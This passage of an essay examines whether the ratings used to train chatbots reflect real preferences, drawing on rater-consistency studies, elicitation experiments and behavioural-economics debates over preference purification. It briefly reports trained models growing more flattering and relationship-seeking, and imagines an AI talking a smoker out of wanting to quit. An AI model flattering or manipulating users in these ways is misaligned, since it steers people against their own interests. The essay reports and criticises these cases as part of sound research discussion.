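Here r is the reward score. If raters pick A over B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, so A's score should exceed B's by ln 3, or about 1.1.

A newer method, direct preference optimization, does without a separate reward model. It scores a response by how much more likely the chatbot is to produce it after training than before:

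score = β × ln(probability after training / probability before training)

The number β controls how far training can move the chatbot from where it started. If β is 0.5, tripling the probability of A and cutting the probability of B to a third also gives a gap of 1.1.

Both methods assume that raters' picks reflect preferences they already have. But a 75% majority for A can arise in several ways. Every rater might lean towards A and pick it three times in four. Three-quarters of raters might firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. Or half might firmly prefer A while the other half have no preference and pick at random. The gap in scores is 1.1 in all three cases, including the last, where half the raters had no preference.

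Ghafouri and colleagues write a rater's latent preference as 0, 1 or ∅, where ∅ means the rater has no preference. Every recorded pick is 0 or 1, so developers can detect a missing preference only by asking again, ideally with different wording or with the responses in a different order.

### When the same person rates similar things

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated questions in two existing datasets. PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, contains conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 AI models. People rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the underlying score from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were on a scale from 0 to 100.

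The researchers used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

Similar prompts are not identical, however, and many of these differences are reasonable. The PluriHarms figures come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other. After allowing for this, they classed 78 of the 673 (about 12%) as strongly inconsistent. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses, so people were rating different text in the rest.

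A robustness check in the same paper gives a much higher rate for PRISM, 55%, but it covers 43,933 pairs instead of 683. PRISM raters scored up to four responses to the same opening prompt, which would produce roughly that many pairs. If the check used those pairs, much of the 55% may come from raters scoring good answers above bad ones, as they were supposed to.

The strictest test includes only the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, the response and the AI model were all the same. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by hand:

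| Class | Cases | Example | Ratings by one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | The AI answers "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | The AI avoids saying whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | The AI repeats the user's question word for word | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | The AI agrees that leading an insurrection makes someone a bad person | 63, 85 |

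These percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. The classification also depended largely on the content of the exchange. All 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, counted as non-attitudes because the researchers could not think of a preference someone might have about them. None of the 18 exchanges that involved opinions, values or tasks counted as non-attitudes. The 57% therefore mostly reflects how many of the 44 exchanges were small talk or simple questions of fact.

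The person who rated the greeting 10, 50 and 100 may also have been comparing it with different responses each time. Suppose she gives one greeting 100 and another 80 on Monday, then gives them 50 and 30 on Tuesday. Each score falls by 50 points, but she prefers the same greeting on both days, so a reward model that learns from comparisons would learn the same preference from either day. For training, how often people reverse a choice between the same two options matters more than how much their scores shift.

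In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The analysis covers 404 people who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with shuffled layouts to make people less likely to remember them.

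On average, people changed their answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed it more often when some features favoured one patient and some favoured the other, as random utility theory predicts. But Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each person's choices in each session and found that the models' predictions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, which suggests some real change as well as random error. Some people came to rely on fewer features, which may be because they discovered which ones they cared about or because they grew tired of weighing eight at once.

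### Wording and harm

The clearest evidence about wording in PluriHarms comes from the three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent. In 17% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Nobody rated the same wording twice, so some of these differences could be noise. The averages help separate noise from the effect of wording. For the reactor prompts, one version averaged 80 and the other 65, which suggests that the wording mattered. For two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48 and 49. If the wording affected those people, it raised about as many ratings as it lowered.

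Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of consistency. They grouped the prompts by type of harm, such as self-harm or invasion of privacy, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a group. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. People with below-median scores, whose ratings were more consistent, rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than people with above-median scores. They report that in simulated panels of five raters, filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority judgment on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

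According to an appendix, judgments changed on 17 prompts when the panels contained only consistent raters and on 11 when they contained only inconsistent ones. If the 18.6% figure combines both counts, removing the inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of judgments.

The measure can also penalize people for making distinctions. Suppose five prompts about cruelty to animals range from mild to horrific. One person scores all five between 90 and 100. Another gives them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The second person's ratings vary much more, but she might give the same ratings next week. Removing people like her would make the remaining panel stricter whether or not she had real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

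They also answer several objections, including that a better statistical model of noise could solve the problem, for example by estimating each rater's reliability. They reply that non-attitudes and constructed preferences need different treatment, because a non-attitude contains no information about values, while a constructed preference contains some as long as the wording stays the same. They add that inconsistency is not random, since it is associated with more permissive ratings of harm. The first reply is stronger, because the second relies on the measure that penalizes distinctions.

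Another objection is that raters were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they depend on wording and content. The kidney study supports the claim about attention checks, and the reactor prompts support the claim about wording. The link with content is weaker evidence, because in the PRISM cases it came largely from how the researchers classified the exchanges. Raters can also pass every attention check and still rate repetitive exchanges, such as a tenth greeting in one afternoon, without thinking.

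### Choices or instructions

Developers could instead ask people to describe what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well this works with 267 people, who each made 13 choices between lotteries. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose between similar lotteries for them, with real money at stake. They could look back at their own choices while writing. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves, and the researchers checked how many of these Claude Opus 4.5 could predict:

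| What the AI received | New choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

Knowing the choices added 9 points over knowing nothing about the person, and knowing the instructions added 6. Two well-chosen lottery questions were as useful as the instructions.

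Ellis and Huang conclude that people find it hard to put their preferences into words. The pattern in their choices can clearly be described, because Claude had the same information as the participants and wrote instructions that worked almost as well as the choices themselves. Effort may explain part of the gap between Claude's instructions and the participants', since Claude's were more than six times as long. The result also depends on who writes the instructions. Those written by another model, GPT-5.4, did no better than people's own, although GPT-5.4 predicted 74% of choices when it used Claude's.

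None of this shows that the participants had preferences before they started. Someone might make up a rule during the first few lotteries, such as avoiding any risk of getting nothing, and then keep using it. Claude could work out the rule from their choices and describe it, even though they didn't have it beforehand. The test also favoured choices over instructions, because the answers to be predicted were choices too. Contingent weighting implies that people weigh the odds and the prizes differently when they choose than when they describe what they want. If so, their instructions will predict their choices poorly even if they express themselves perfectly.

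The evidence from the people who were hardest to predict is also ambiguous. Each additional contradiction of the kind Allais described lowered accuracy by about 4 points for instructions and 2.6 points for choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe, but their preferences could equally be less settled.

It would help to know how consistently people answer the same question. Suppose participants had answered the new questions twice and given the same answer 62% of the time. If the questions were all equally hard, even someone who knew which way each person leaned on each question could have predicted only about 75% of the answers, and participants would have had little left to put into words. If they had repeated 95% of their answers, both the choices and the instructions would have missed much of what was stable.

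Participants were also poor judges of which method suited them. When one method worked better, 56% of people picked it, which is not clearly more than chance. When an AI had both a person's instructions and her choices, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. Whether a person's instructions or choices count for more may therefore depend on which company's model she uses.

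### What people say they value in a response

PRISM participants also said in advance how much they valued seven qualities in an AI's responses, such as being factual, creative or safe. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared these priorities with 29,347 ratings by 1,396 of the participants. The survey had not asked about length, yet length had the strongest association with the ratings. A response one standard deviation longer than the alternatives scored about 5.6 points higher. Responses with more lists and headings also tended to score higher, while those with refusals or disclaimers tended to score lower.

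On average, the qualities people said they valued did not predict how they responded to text features meant to represent those qualities, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety. But people gave higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong on the qualities they valued. The first result may therefore be due to poor measures, since counting cautionary phrases is a crude way to measure safety. Raters also tended to see longer responses as more factual, so someone who says she wants facts may reward length without intending to.

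More specific statements predicted ratings better. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones, and their general priorities did not predict this. Chen and colleagues also found stable differences between people in how much length mattered, but with about six conversations per person, they could not measure any individual's taste well. They predicted which response someone would rate higher with 65.8% accuracy, and adding personal information raised this by at most 0.13 percentage points. A better model of what raters in general liked raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

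Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *PRISM-X*, when they invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years. In blind tests, people preferred models trained on the PRISM ratings to the same model without that training, so the ratings had evidently captured something that lasted. But a model adapted to each person's own earlier ratings did only slightly better than one trained on everyone's ratings. Training also made the responses longer and more flattering, and increased language that seeks a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues warn that people may reward these traits in a short test even though they could be harmful over time.

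### Helping people form a view

If people often form their preferences while rating, developers could help them do it carefully, as Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed for environmental surveys. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system for this:

1. The system shows a person several varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour and asks for an opinion on each.
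2. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others to consider.
3. The person says which features matter, and can go back and change earlier opinions.
4. The system finds the new example it is least sure about and asks for an opinion on that. If it puts the chance that the person will approve at p, its uncertainty is 1 − |p − (1 − p)|. This is 0.2 when p is 0.9, and 0.9 when p is 0.55.
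5. The language model then uses the whole conversation to judge further examples on the person's behalf.

In the first study, 21 participants taught the system what they meant by respectful behaviour in a simple game about picking apples in an orchard with several owners. They then labelled 50 examples themselves. The system agreed with their labels on examples it had not seen 68% of the time, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective conversation. These figures give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful examples. In the second study, nine participants judged dilemmas for a driverless car, and the corresponding figures were 65% and 53%. With so few people, the size of this second gain is very uncertain. A simple neural network trained on 30 of each person's labels reached 79% on the dilemmas, but it needed five times as many examples as the system did.

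The order of the steps makes the gains hard to interpret. Participants labelled the examples after talking to the system, so if it had changed their minds, it would also have agreed with them more. In interviews, several participants said that the system's suggestions had led them to revise what they meant by respect. Blair and colleagues regard this as a benefit of reflection, and it may have been. They could have tested whether the suggestions determined the result by randomly varying which features the system suggested to each person. If people's definitions then emphasized whichever feature they had heard about, such as litter or boundaries, the system would have supplied part of the preference it was measuring.

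Interviews are another method. In 2024 Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about the values an AI should follow when advising on divisive subjects such as abortion. About 89% felt well represented by the process. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) reports that a large majority of respondents thought an AI interview captured their views much better than a standardized survey. These findings are a good reason to prefer interviews if the aim is for people to recognize themselves in the result. They are weaker evidence that people held those views beforehand, because people may feel well understood by an interviewer that has just helped them make up their minds.

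Longer contact with an AI can change what people want from it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a study in which people talked to an AI every day for a month about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. The table shows how many named an AI as a preferred partner for discussing personal issues:

| Assigned topic | First day | Last day |
|---|---|---|
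| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for their different starting levels. People who had talked about personal matters may have discovered that they liked doing so, as Plott would expect, or they may have formed a new habit. In either case, a developer who asked them only at the end would have measured a preference that the product had helped produce.

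### Governing how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems cannot avoid influencing what people want, so developers should limit and direct that influence instead of treating preferences as a fixed target. In their model, a person's preferences (θ) and beliefs (b) change over time along with the state of the world (x). The next state of all three depends on their current state, on what the AI does (a), and on how it presents information and choices (m):

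(x, θ, b) at the next step depends on (x, θ, b, a, m) now

The AI tries to improve the person's well-being within five constraints. Each one leaves something for a person or an institution to decide:

| Constraint | What it requires | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The AI does not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values | How much conflict is too much |
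| Reflective endorsement | The person would not reject the result when looking back | When to ask, and what to compare the result with |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to where they would have gone otherwise | What "otherwise" means |
| Epistemic integrity | The AI does not make a person's factual beliefs less accurate | What counts as good evidence |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The AI keeps options open when a person's preferences are unclear | Which options are worth keeping |

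Bounded influence shows how such a limit might work. Suppose the accountant talks to an AI career adviser for three weeks. The weight she gives to pay would have stayed at 0.40 without the adviser, but it rises to 0.45, then 0.50, then 0.55. The weekly gaps from 0.40 are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, which add up to 0.30. If the limit is 0.20 for any single week and 0.25 in total, the adviser stays within the weekly limit but exceeds the total limit.

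An AI could satisfy some of these constraints in ways that few people would want. For example, a smoker who wishes she could quit has conflicting preferences, and an AI could remove the conflict by persuading her to stop wanting to quit. Reflective endorsement may not prevent this, because Kanwal and Tran judge the result by the preferences the person has at the end, and a smoker who no longer wants to quit might approve of the change. Bounded influence would limit how much the AI could influence her, but it would equally limit an AI that was helping her quit.

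Someone therefore has to judge which changes are good. Kanwal and Tran accept this, saying that alignment is underdetermined without a view on which changes count as improvements, and that addiction or discrimination may call for more intervention than a strict limit on influence would allow. They also discuss an earlier proposal by Micah Carroll and colleagues, meant to avoid such judgments by allowing only actions at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference a person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes that test, so an AI that followed it might rarely do anything useful.

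Kanwal and Tran can fairly reply that a chatbot built without explicit limits on its influence also changes people, and that its developers have made the same judgments without stating them. Teachers and doctors face this problem too, but a student usually knows who her teacher is and can argue back or change schools. A company, by contrast, could set the limits for millions of people who never learn what they are. Letting each user set her own limits would help, though she might form her view of how much influence is acceptable while choosing them.

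To limit an AI's influence, a developer also needs a way to measure it. If a person's ratings of the same response can differ by 30 points when nobody is trying to persuade her, the developer cannot tell from two ratings whether the AI has shifted her rating by 10 points. An experiment comparing large groups of people who do and don't use the AI could detect an average shift of that size, but it could miss influence that pushed people in opposite directions.

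## What to count as a person's preference when the answers conflict

People who have to act on conflicting answers often cannot wait for better ones. Suppose the accountant has taken the county job, and the county is about to introduce one of two bonus plans. Plan A gives her a 90% chance of earning $1,000, which she gets if her department meets an easy target. Plan B gives her a 20% chance of earning $5,000, which she gets if the department meets a hard one. The average payoffs are $900 for plan A and $1,000 for plan B. She picks plan A when the county asks her to choose, but when it asks for the lowest sum she would accept in place of each plan, she says $700 for plan A and $1,300 for plan B. Players in Las Vegas gave the same kind of conflicting answers about bets, but the county has to record one plan as her preference.

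### Correcting the mistake

Many behavioural economists would say that at least one of her answers is a mistake, and that the county should work out what she would have said without the mistake. Hausman calls this preference purification. In the best-known version, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler ask what people would choose if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and perfect self-control. Preferences defined this way closely resemble the informed desires that Sidgwick and Brandt wrote about.

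Purification works well when we can identify the mistake from facts outside the person's mind. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives the example of energy suppliers that sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs. Customers often fail to pick the cheapest, and since they surely want to pay less, it is reasonable to call that an error. The mistake is harder to identify in a 1990 experiment, where students who had received a free coffee mug wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug seems a poor reason to value it at twice as much, but from that alone we can't tell whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

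In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a statistical correction for professionals who decide on someone else's behalf, such as a doctor whose unconscious patient once filled in a survey. Using the patient's answers, the doctor fits a psychological model in which people distort probabilities and give extra weight to losses. The doctor then removes both distortions and bases the decision on the preferences that remain, which obey expected utility theory.

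Suppose the accountant's prices fit a model in which she values money in proportion to its amount, but treats a 90% chance as if it were 70% and a 20% chance as if it were 26%:

Plan A: 0.70 × $1,000 = $700

Plan B: 0.26 × $5,000 = $1,300

With the true chances, plan A is worth $900 and plan B is worth $1,000, so plan B is still worth more. But the county could start from her choice instead. With the same distortions, and a utility of 0 for getting nothing, she would choose plan A only if 0.70 × u($1,000) is more than 0.26 × u($5,000), so $5,000 must be worth less than 2.7 times as much to her as $1,000. With the true chances, plan A is then worth 0.9 × u($1,000), and plan B is worth less than 0.54 × u($1,000). The same correction therefore supports plan A when the county starts from her choice, although it supports plan B when the county starts from her prices.

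Infante and his coauthors also doubt that such a correction removes an error. The accountant has just read that plan B has a 20% chance of paying, and she would say 20% if asked. The model shows that she answers as if she believed something false, which is different from believing it.

### The inner rational agent

Their deeper objection is that purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists who purify preferences assume that without inattention and weak will, people's preferences would be consistent and unaffected by context, even though nobody believes in the inner agent literally. Psychologists can explain the effects of context without that assumption. For example, customers pay more attention to the food at the front of a cafeteria counter, so they give its good points more weight.

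Infante and colleagues imagine a man, Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the display. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but far more intelligence, memory and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how cake and fruit would affect his health and enjoyment. If those facts do not settle how to weigh enjoyment against health, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following his inclination, which depends on the display just as Joe's does. He could make up a ranking to be consistent, but it would be strange to call that a preference Joe already had.

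Hausman replied that purification does not need an inner agent, because ordinary facts about Joe can be enough. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, an economist can conclude that fruit suits his own priorities better. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answered that regret depends on context too. Joe regrets the cake when he stands in front of a mirror, but if he had gone to the cafeteria hungry and without enough money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit.

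This answer seems too quick in some cases. If Joe regrets the cake on most days and in most moods, and hardly ever regrets the fruit, that is decent evidence about what matters to him, even if no single moment has special authority. But such evidence is often missing. The accountant, for example, has no history of regretting bonus plans. Hausman also suggested experiments that present the options without bias, but Infante and colleagues point out that choosing and pricing give different results and neither is obviously biased.

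Thoma (2024), in *Reply to Hausman*, suggests one reason a search for the underlying preference may fail. People often have in mind a set of partial evaluations, such as a liking for reliable income, rather than a total ranking.

### Asking which answer is really hers

Kahneman defended a more modest kind of purification in emails with Sugden in 2015. Sugden had expected him to agree with the criticism of the inner rational agent, since it resembled Kahneman's own criticism of Plott. Instead, according to Sugden, Kahneman replied that people have preferences about the contexts in which they choose, and that they often feel some choices, such as those they make when they are calm or have time to think, express their "true self" better than others.

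His evidence included an informal test in which people considered whether a theatregoer who had lost her ticket would buy another, and whether she would still buy a ticket if she had lost the same amount in cash instead. People who considered the lost ticket first often said no, then switched to buying when they considered the lost cash. People who considered the cash first said they would buy, and kept that answer for the lost ticket. Kahneman concluded that people thought their answer about the cash, which takes a broader view of their money, better reflected what they wanted.

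The county could run a similar test by showing employees their conflicting answers, with half seeing their choice first and the rest seeing their prices first. If most people in both groups gave up their prices, the county would have some reason to trust the choices. Kahneman accepted that some conflicts have no resolution. He wrote that people were "dumbfounded" when they saw that they had answered the two versions of the disease problem differently, and that neither answer seemed more truly theirs.

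This is probably the best version of purification, because it can fail. The evidence for it is thin, though, since Kahneman described informal observations rather than a published experiment. Sugden thinks people's ideas about their true selves may also change with context, and he doubts the idea of a true self altogether.

### Rankings that no choice contradicts

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), Bernheim and Rangel rank options by what a person chooses, without looking for a preference beneath the choices. They rank A above B only if the person never chooses B when A is available. This must hold for every way of presenting the options that the analyst considers valid but irrelevant to how good they are, such as the order of a list.

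If the county promised to give the accountant whichever plan she priced higher, pricing would be a second way of choosing between the plans. She would get plan A by one method and plan B by the other, so the rule would not rank either plan above the other.

The result is less obvious if her prices are real selling prices for each plan on its own. In that case she has never chosen plan B over plan A. Her prices imply that she would take $1,000 over plan A, and plan B over $1,000. Together with her choice of plan A over plan B, this makes a cycle. To apply the rule, the county also has to know what she would pick from all three:

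| Her pick from all three | Rankings that survive | Pair left unranked |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | A over B, B over $1,000 | A and $1,000 |
| Plan B | B over $1,000, $1,000 over A | A and B |
| $1,000 | $1,000 over A, A over B | B and $1,000 |

The cycle disappears in every case, because no option can rank above the one she picks from the full set. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this holds for any number of options, and that no other rule can settle more comparisons without sometimes overruling a choice.

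This rule leaves many comparisons open, but the county can at least measure how far apart the answers are. Suppose that replacing plan A with plan B gives the accountant a gain of $600 according to her prices, but that according to her direct choices she would need an extra $150 to accept the change. A payment of more than $150 is then enough by both methods, and a charge of more than $600 is too much by both. Between those limits the methods give different answers. Because that range includes zero, the county cannot say whether the change alone makes her better or worse off. Bernheim and Rangel define upper and lower bounds of this kind for compensation in general. The bounds move closer together as the conflicts between choices get smaller, until the rule gives the same results as standard welfare economics.

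Taken literally, the rule means that someone who picked plan A 999 times in 1,000 would have no ranking because of one slip. In practice, the county would have to decide which answers are slips, which is a mild form of purification.

Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to discard choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into traffic after looking only to the left, but they don't want to be hit. Similarly, if a short quiz showed that the accountant had misread plan B's 20% chance as 50%, the county should ignore her price for it. Bernheim and Rangel are more sceptical of going by what a person chooses in most situations, since an analyst can always invent more situations of one kind. They also see a problem with letting people say which of their own choices should count, because that is another choice, which may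 conflict with a further choice about it, and so on. So Kahneman's test can provide evidence about the accountant's values, but it can't settle what they are.

### Judging how she formed the preference

If the accountant has to construct a preference between the plans, the county could ask whether she constructed it well. This is the idea behind the building code that Payne and colleagues proposed, which consists of guidelines for reducing known faults in the way people construct preferences. It shares its approach with the proposal that surveyors should work like architects. For the bonus plans, such a code might have six steps:

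1. Decide what the answer is for.
2. Check that she understands the chances and the payments.
3. Ask what she wants from a bonus before describing the plans, so that the county can see later whether her aims have shifted to fit her choice.
4. Describe each plan by the chance of getting the bonus and by the chance of missing it, and vary which plan comes first.
5. Help her picture both plans. Under plan B, the chance of getting nothing three years in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, but a single bonus could pay for a new roof.
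6. Show her any conflict between her answers, let her revise either of them, and ask again a week later.

The purpose comes first because Payne and his coauthors think the code should depend on whether the aim is to design something or to predict what people will do. If the county wants to predict how many employees will choose plan A on a two-minute form, it should test them with that form, faults included. To learn which plan would serve them better, it should remove as many of the form's faults as it can.

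A building code lets the county take a new preference seriously without claiming that it already existed. But careful procedures can still lead the same person to different plans. The fifth step could push her towards plan A if the lean years come first, or towards plan B if the roof does. The county also can't use the consistency of her answers to judge the process, since the students who priced unpleasant sounds were quite consistent after starting from an arbitrary number. An hour of careful thought for each of 2,000 employees would also take 2,000 hours, which is a lot of time for a decision about a bonus.

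### Leaving the choice with her

The county could also try to expand her opportunities instead of satisfying her preferences. Under the opportunity criterion, which Sugden proposed in 2004, an arrangement is better if it gives people more opportunity to get what they might want, whether or not their preferences are consistent. The county would let each employee choose either plan and perhaps switch every year. Economists usually address their advice to a planner who wants to do people good, but Sugden addresses the citizens themselves, who may know that their choices depend on context and still want officials to respect those choices.

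In *James M. Buchanan*, Rizzo (2013) finds a related argument in the economist's view that choosing is a process of invention in which people partly create themselves. If Buchanan was right, the case for letting people choose rests on their autonomy. Preference reversals do not affect this argument, though they make it hard to defend free choice as a way of satisfying existing preferences. The autonomy argument is more convincing for choosing a career than for ticking a box on a bonus form.

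Opportunity is the most attractive answer when the county can offer both plans, because the county does not need to know which one she prefers. It gives much less guidance when everyone must get the same thing, such as a restored marsh or a road safety programme, or when a patient is unconscious. More options can also leave people worse off, judged by some of their own choices. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who takes strawberry jam over any single alternative, but leaves with nothing when there are 30 flavours.

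### When every arrangement has an effect

Even if the county offers both plans, it has to list one first and decide what happens to people who never return the form. Sunstein and Thaler made this point in 2003 with a cafeteria example. The director has to put some food at the front of the counter, and whatever she puts there will sell better. She cannot give customers what they would choose on their own, because what they choose depends on how she arranges the food. They concluded that she should arrange it in the way she thinks will make the customers best off.

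They are right that she cannot defer to preferences that do not exist. But their conclusion does not follow from that alone, because she could also rotate the dishes or let the customers vote on the layout. It is also in tension with their aim of making people better off by their own judgment. As Infante and colleagues point out, if those judgments also depend on the display, the director cannot use them to choose the display. She may still be able to rely on more limited values that hold in every context, such as the wish to avoid food poisoning, which nearly all customers share.

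A less scrupulous institution could use the same reasoning as an excuse. Plan A costs the county $100 less per employee on average, or $200,000 a year for a staff of 2,000. If the county knows that most people pick plan A when asked to choose but put a higher price on plan B, it can get most employees onto plan A by asking them to choose. It would not have lied to anyone, and it could say that it overrode no one's preference because the employees had no settled preference.

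That is a poor defence. People without a settled preference are easier to steer, and they still have an interest in not being steered for someone else's benefit. Hausman and the philosopher Brynn Welch distinguish rational persuasion from "shaping", which uses flaws in people's decision-making to get them to choose a particular option. Infante and his coauthors object that this distinction again assumes an inner rational agent, whose will shaping bypasses. But the county's conduct is objectionable even without such an agent, because it chose the question to get the answer it wanted. Telling employees about this would help but may not be enough, since defaults affected people's choices about end-of-life care even after researchers had pointed them out. It would be safer to have someone with no stake in the result write the questions, and to let people change plans easily later.

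### What to ask and what to report

Anyone who collects stated preferences can take something from each of these positions:

| Step | Position that supports it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in more than one way | Bernheim and Rangel: a ranking should survive a change of question | A longer survey, and earlier answers can influence later ones |
| Repeat some questions unchanged | Purification: slips are mistakes, and repetition shows how common they are | People may remember what they said |
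| Allow "no preference" | Bernheim and Rangel, and Kahneman: some comparisons have no answer | Some people will use it to save effort |
| Record the wording, order and default | Building code: the context is part of how people formed the answer | More data to store and explain |
| Ask for reasons | Building code: reasons help to show whether people understood the options | People may invent reasons, and giving them can change later answers |
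| Report a range | Bernheim and Rangel: the conflict is part of the result | Less help to someone who needs a single figure |
| Let people change their minds later | Opportunity and autonomy | Administration, and some plans cannot be reversed |

It is better to ask for reasons after people have answered, and only in part of the sample, because giving reasons first can change people's answers, as it did for the students who analysed their posters. Half the sample should choose first and half should give prices first, so that an effect of order isn't mistaken for a difference between the methods.

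Repeated questions make it possible to separate noise from systematic shifts. Suppose the county surveys its employees in both ways and gets these results:

| | Puts a higher price on plan A | Puts a higher price on plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses plan A | 28% | 42% |
| Chooses plan B | 3% | 27% |

The county also repeats both questions. About 10% of people change their choice, and about 10% change which plan they price higher. If choices and prices measured the same ranking with that much error, about 10% of people would choose one plan but price the other higher, with about 5% in each direction. Instead, 45% do, nearly all in the same direction, so most of the conflict is a systematic effect of how the question is asked. The county has to repeat both questions because, as Loomes and Pogrebna pointed out, one method may be noisier than the other, and this alone can make contradictions more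 common in one direction.

To report the results honestly, the county would state that support for plan A is 70% when employees choose between the plans and 31% when they price them. It would also state that 55% of employees rank the plans the same way by both methods, and that this group is almost evenly split between the two plans. The survey gives the county no good reason to claim that its staff prefer either plan. The county could offer both, or introduce plan A and tell staff it did so because that plan is cheaper.

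Some users need a single consistent ranking anyway, such as a doctor whose patient is unconscious or a developer training a reward model. For them, Infante and colleagues suggest regularisation, or adjusting the answers to fit a consistent model without claiming to have found what the person really wanted. They compare it to mapping unemployment, where an economist has to assign one location to a job seeker who has two homes. The economist can choose either address as long as nobody takes it for a discovery about where the job seeker really lives. It also helps to check whether the other address would change the conclusion. For the bonus plans, the conclusion does depend on the starting point, since choices favour plan A and prices favour plan B.
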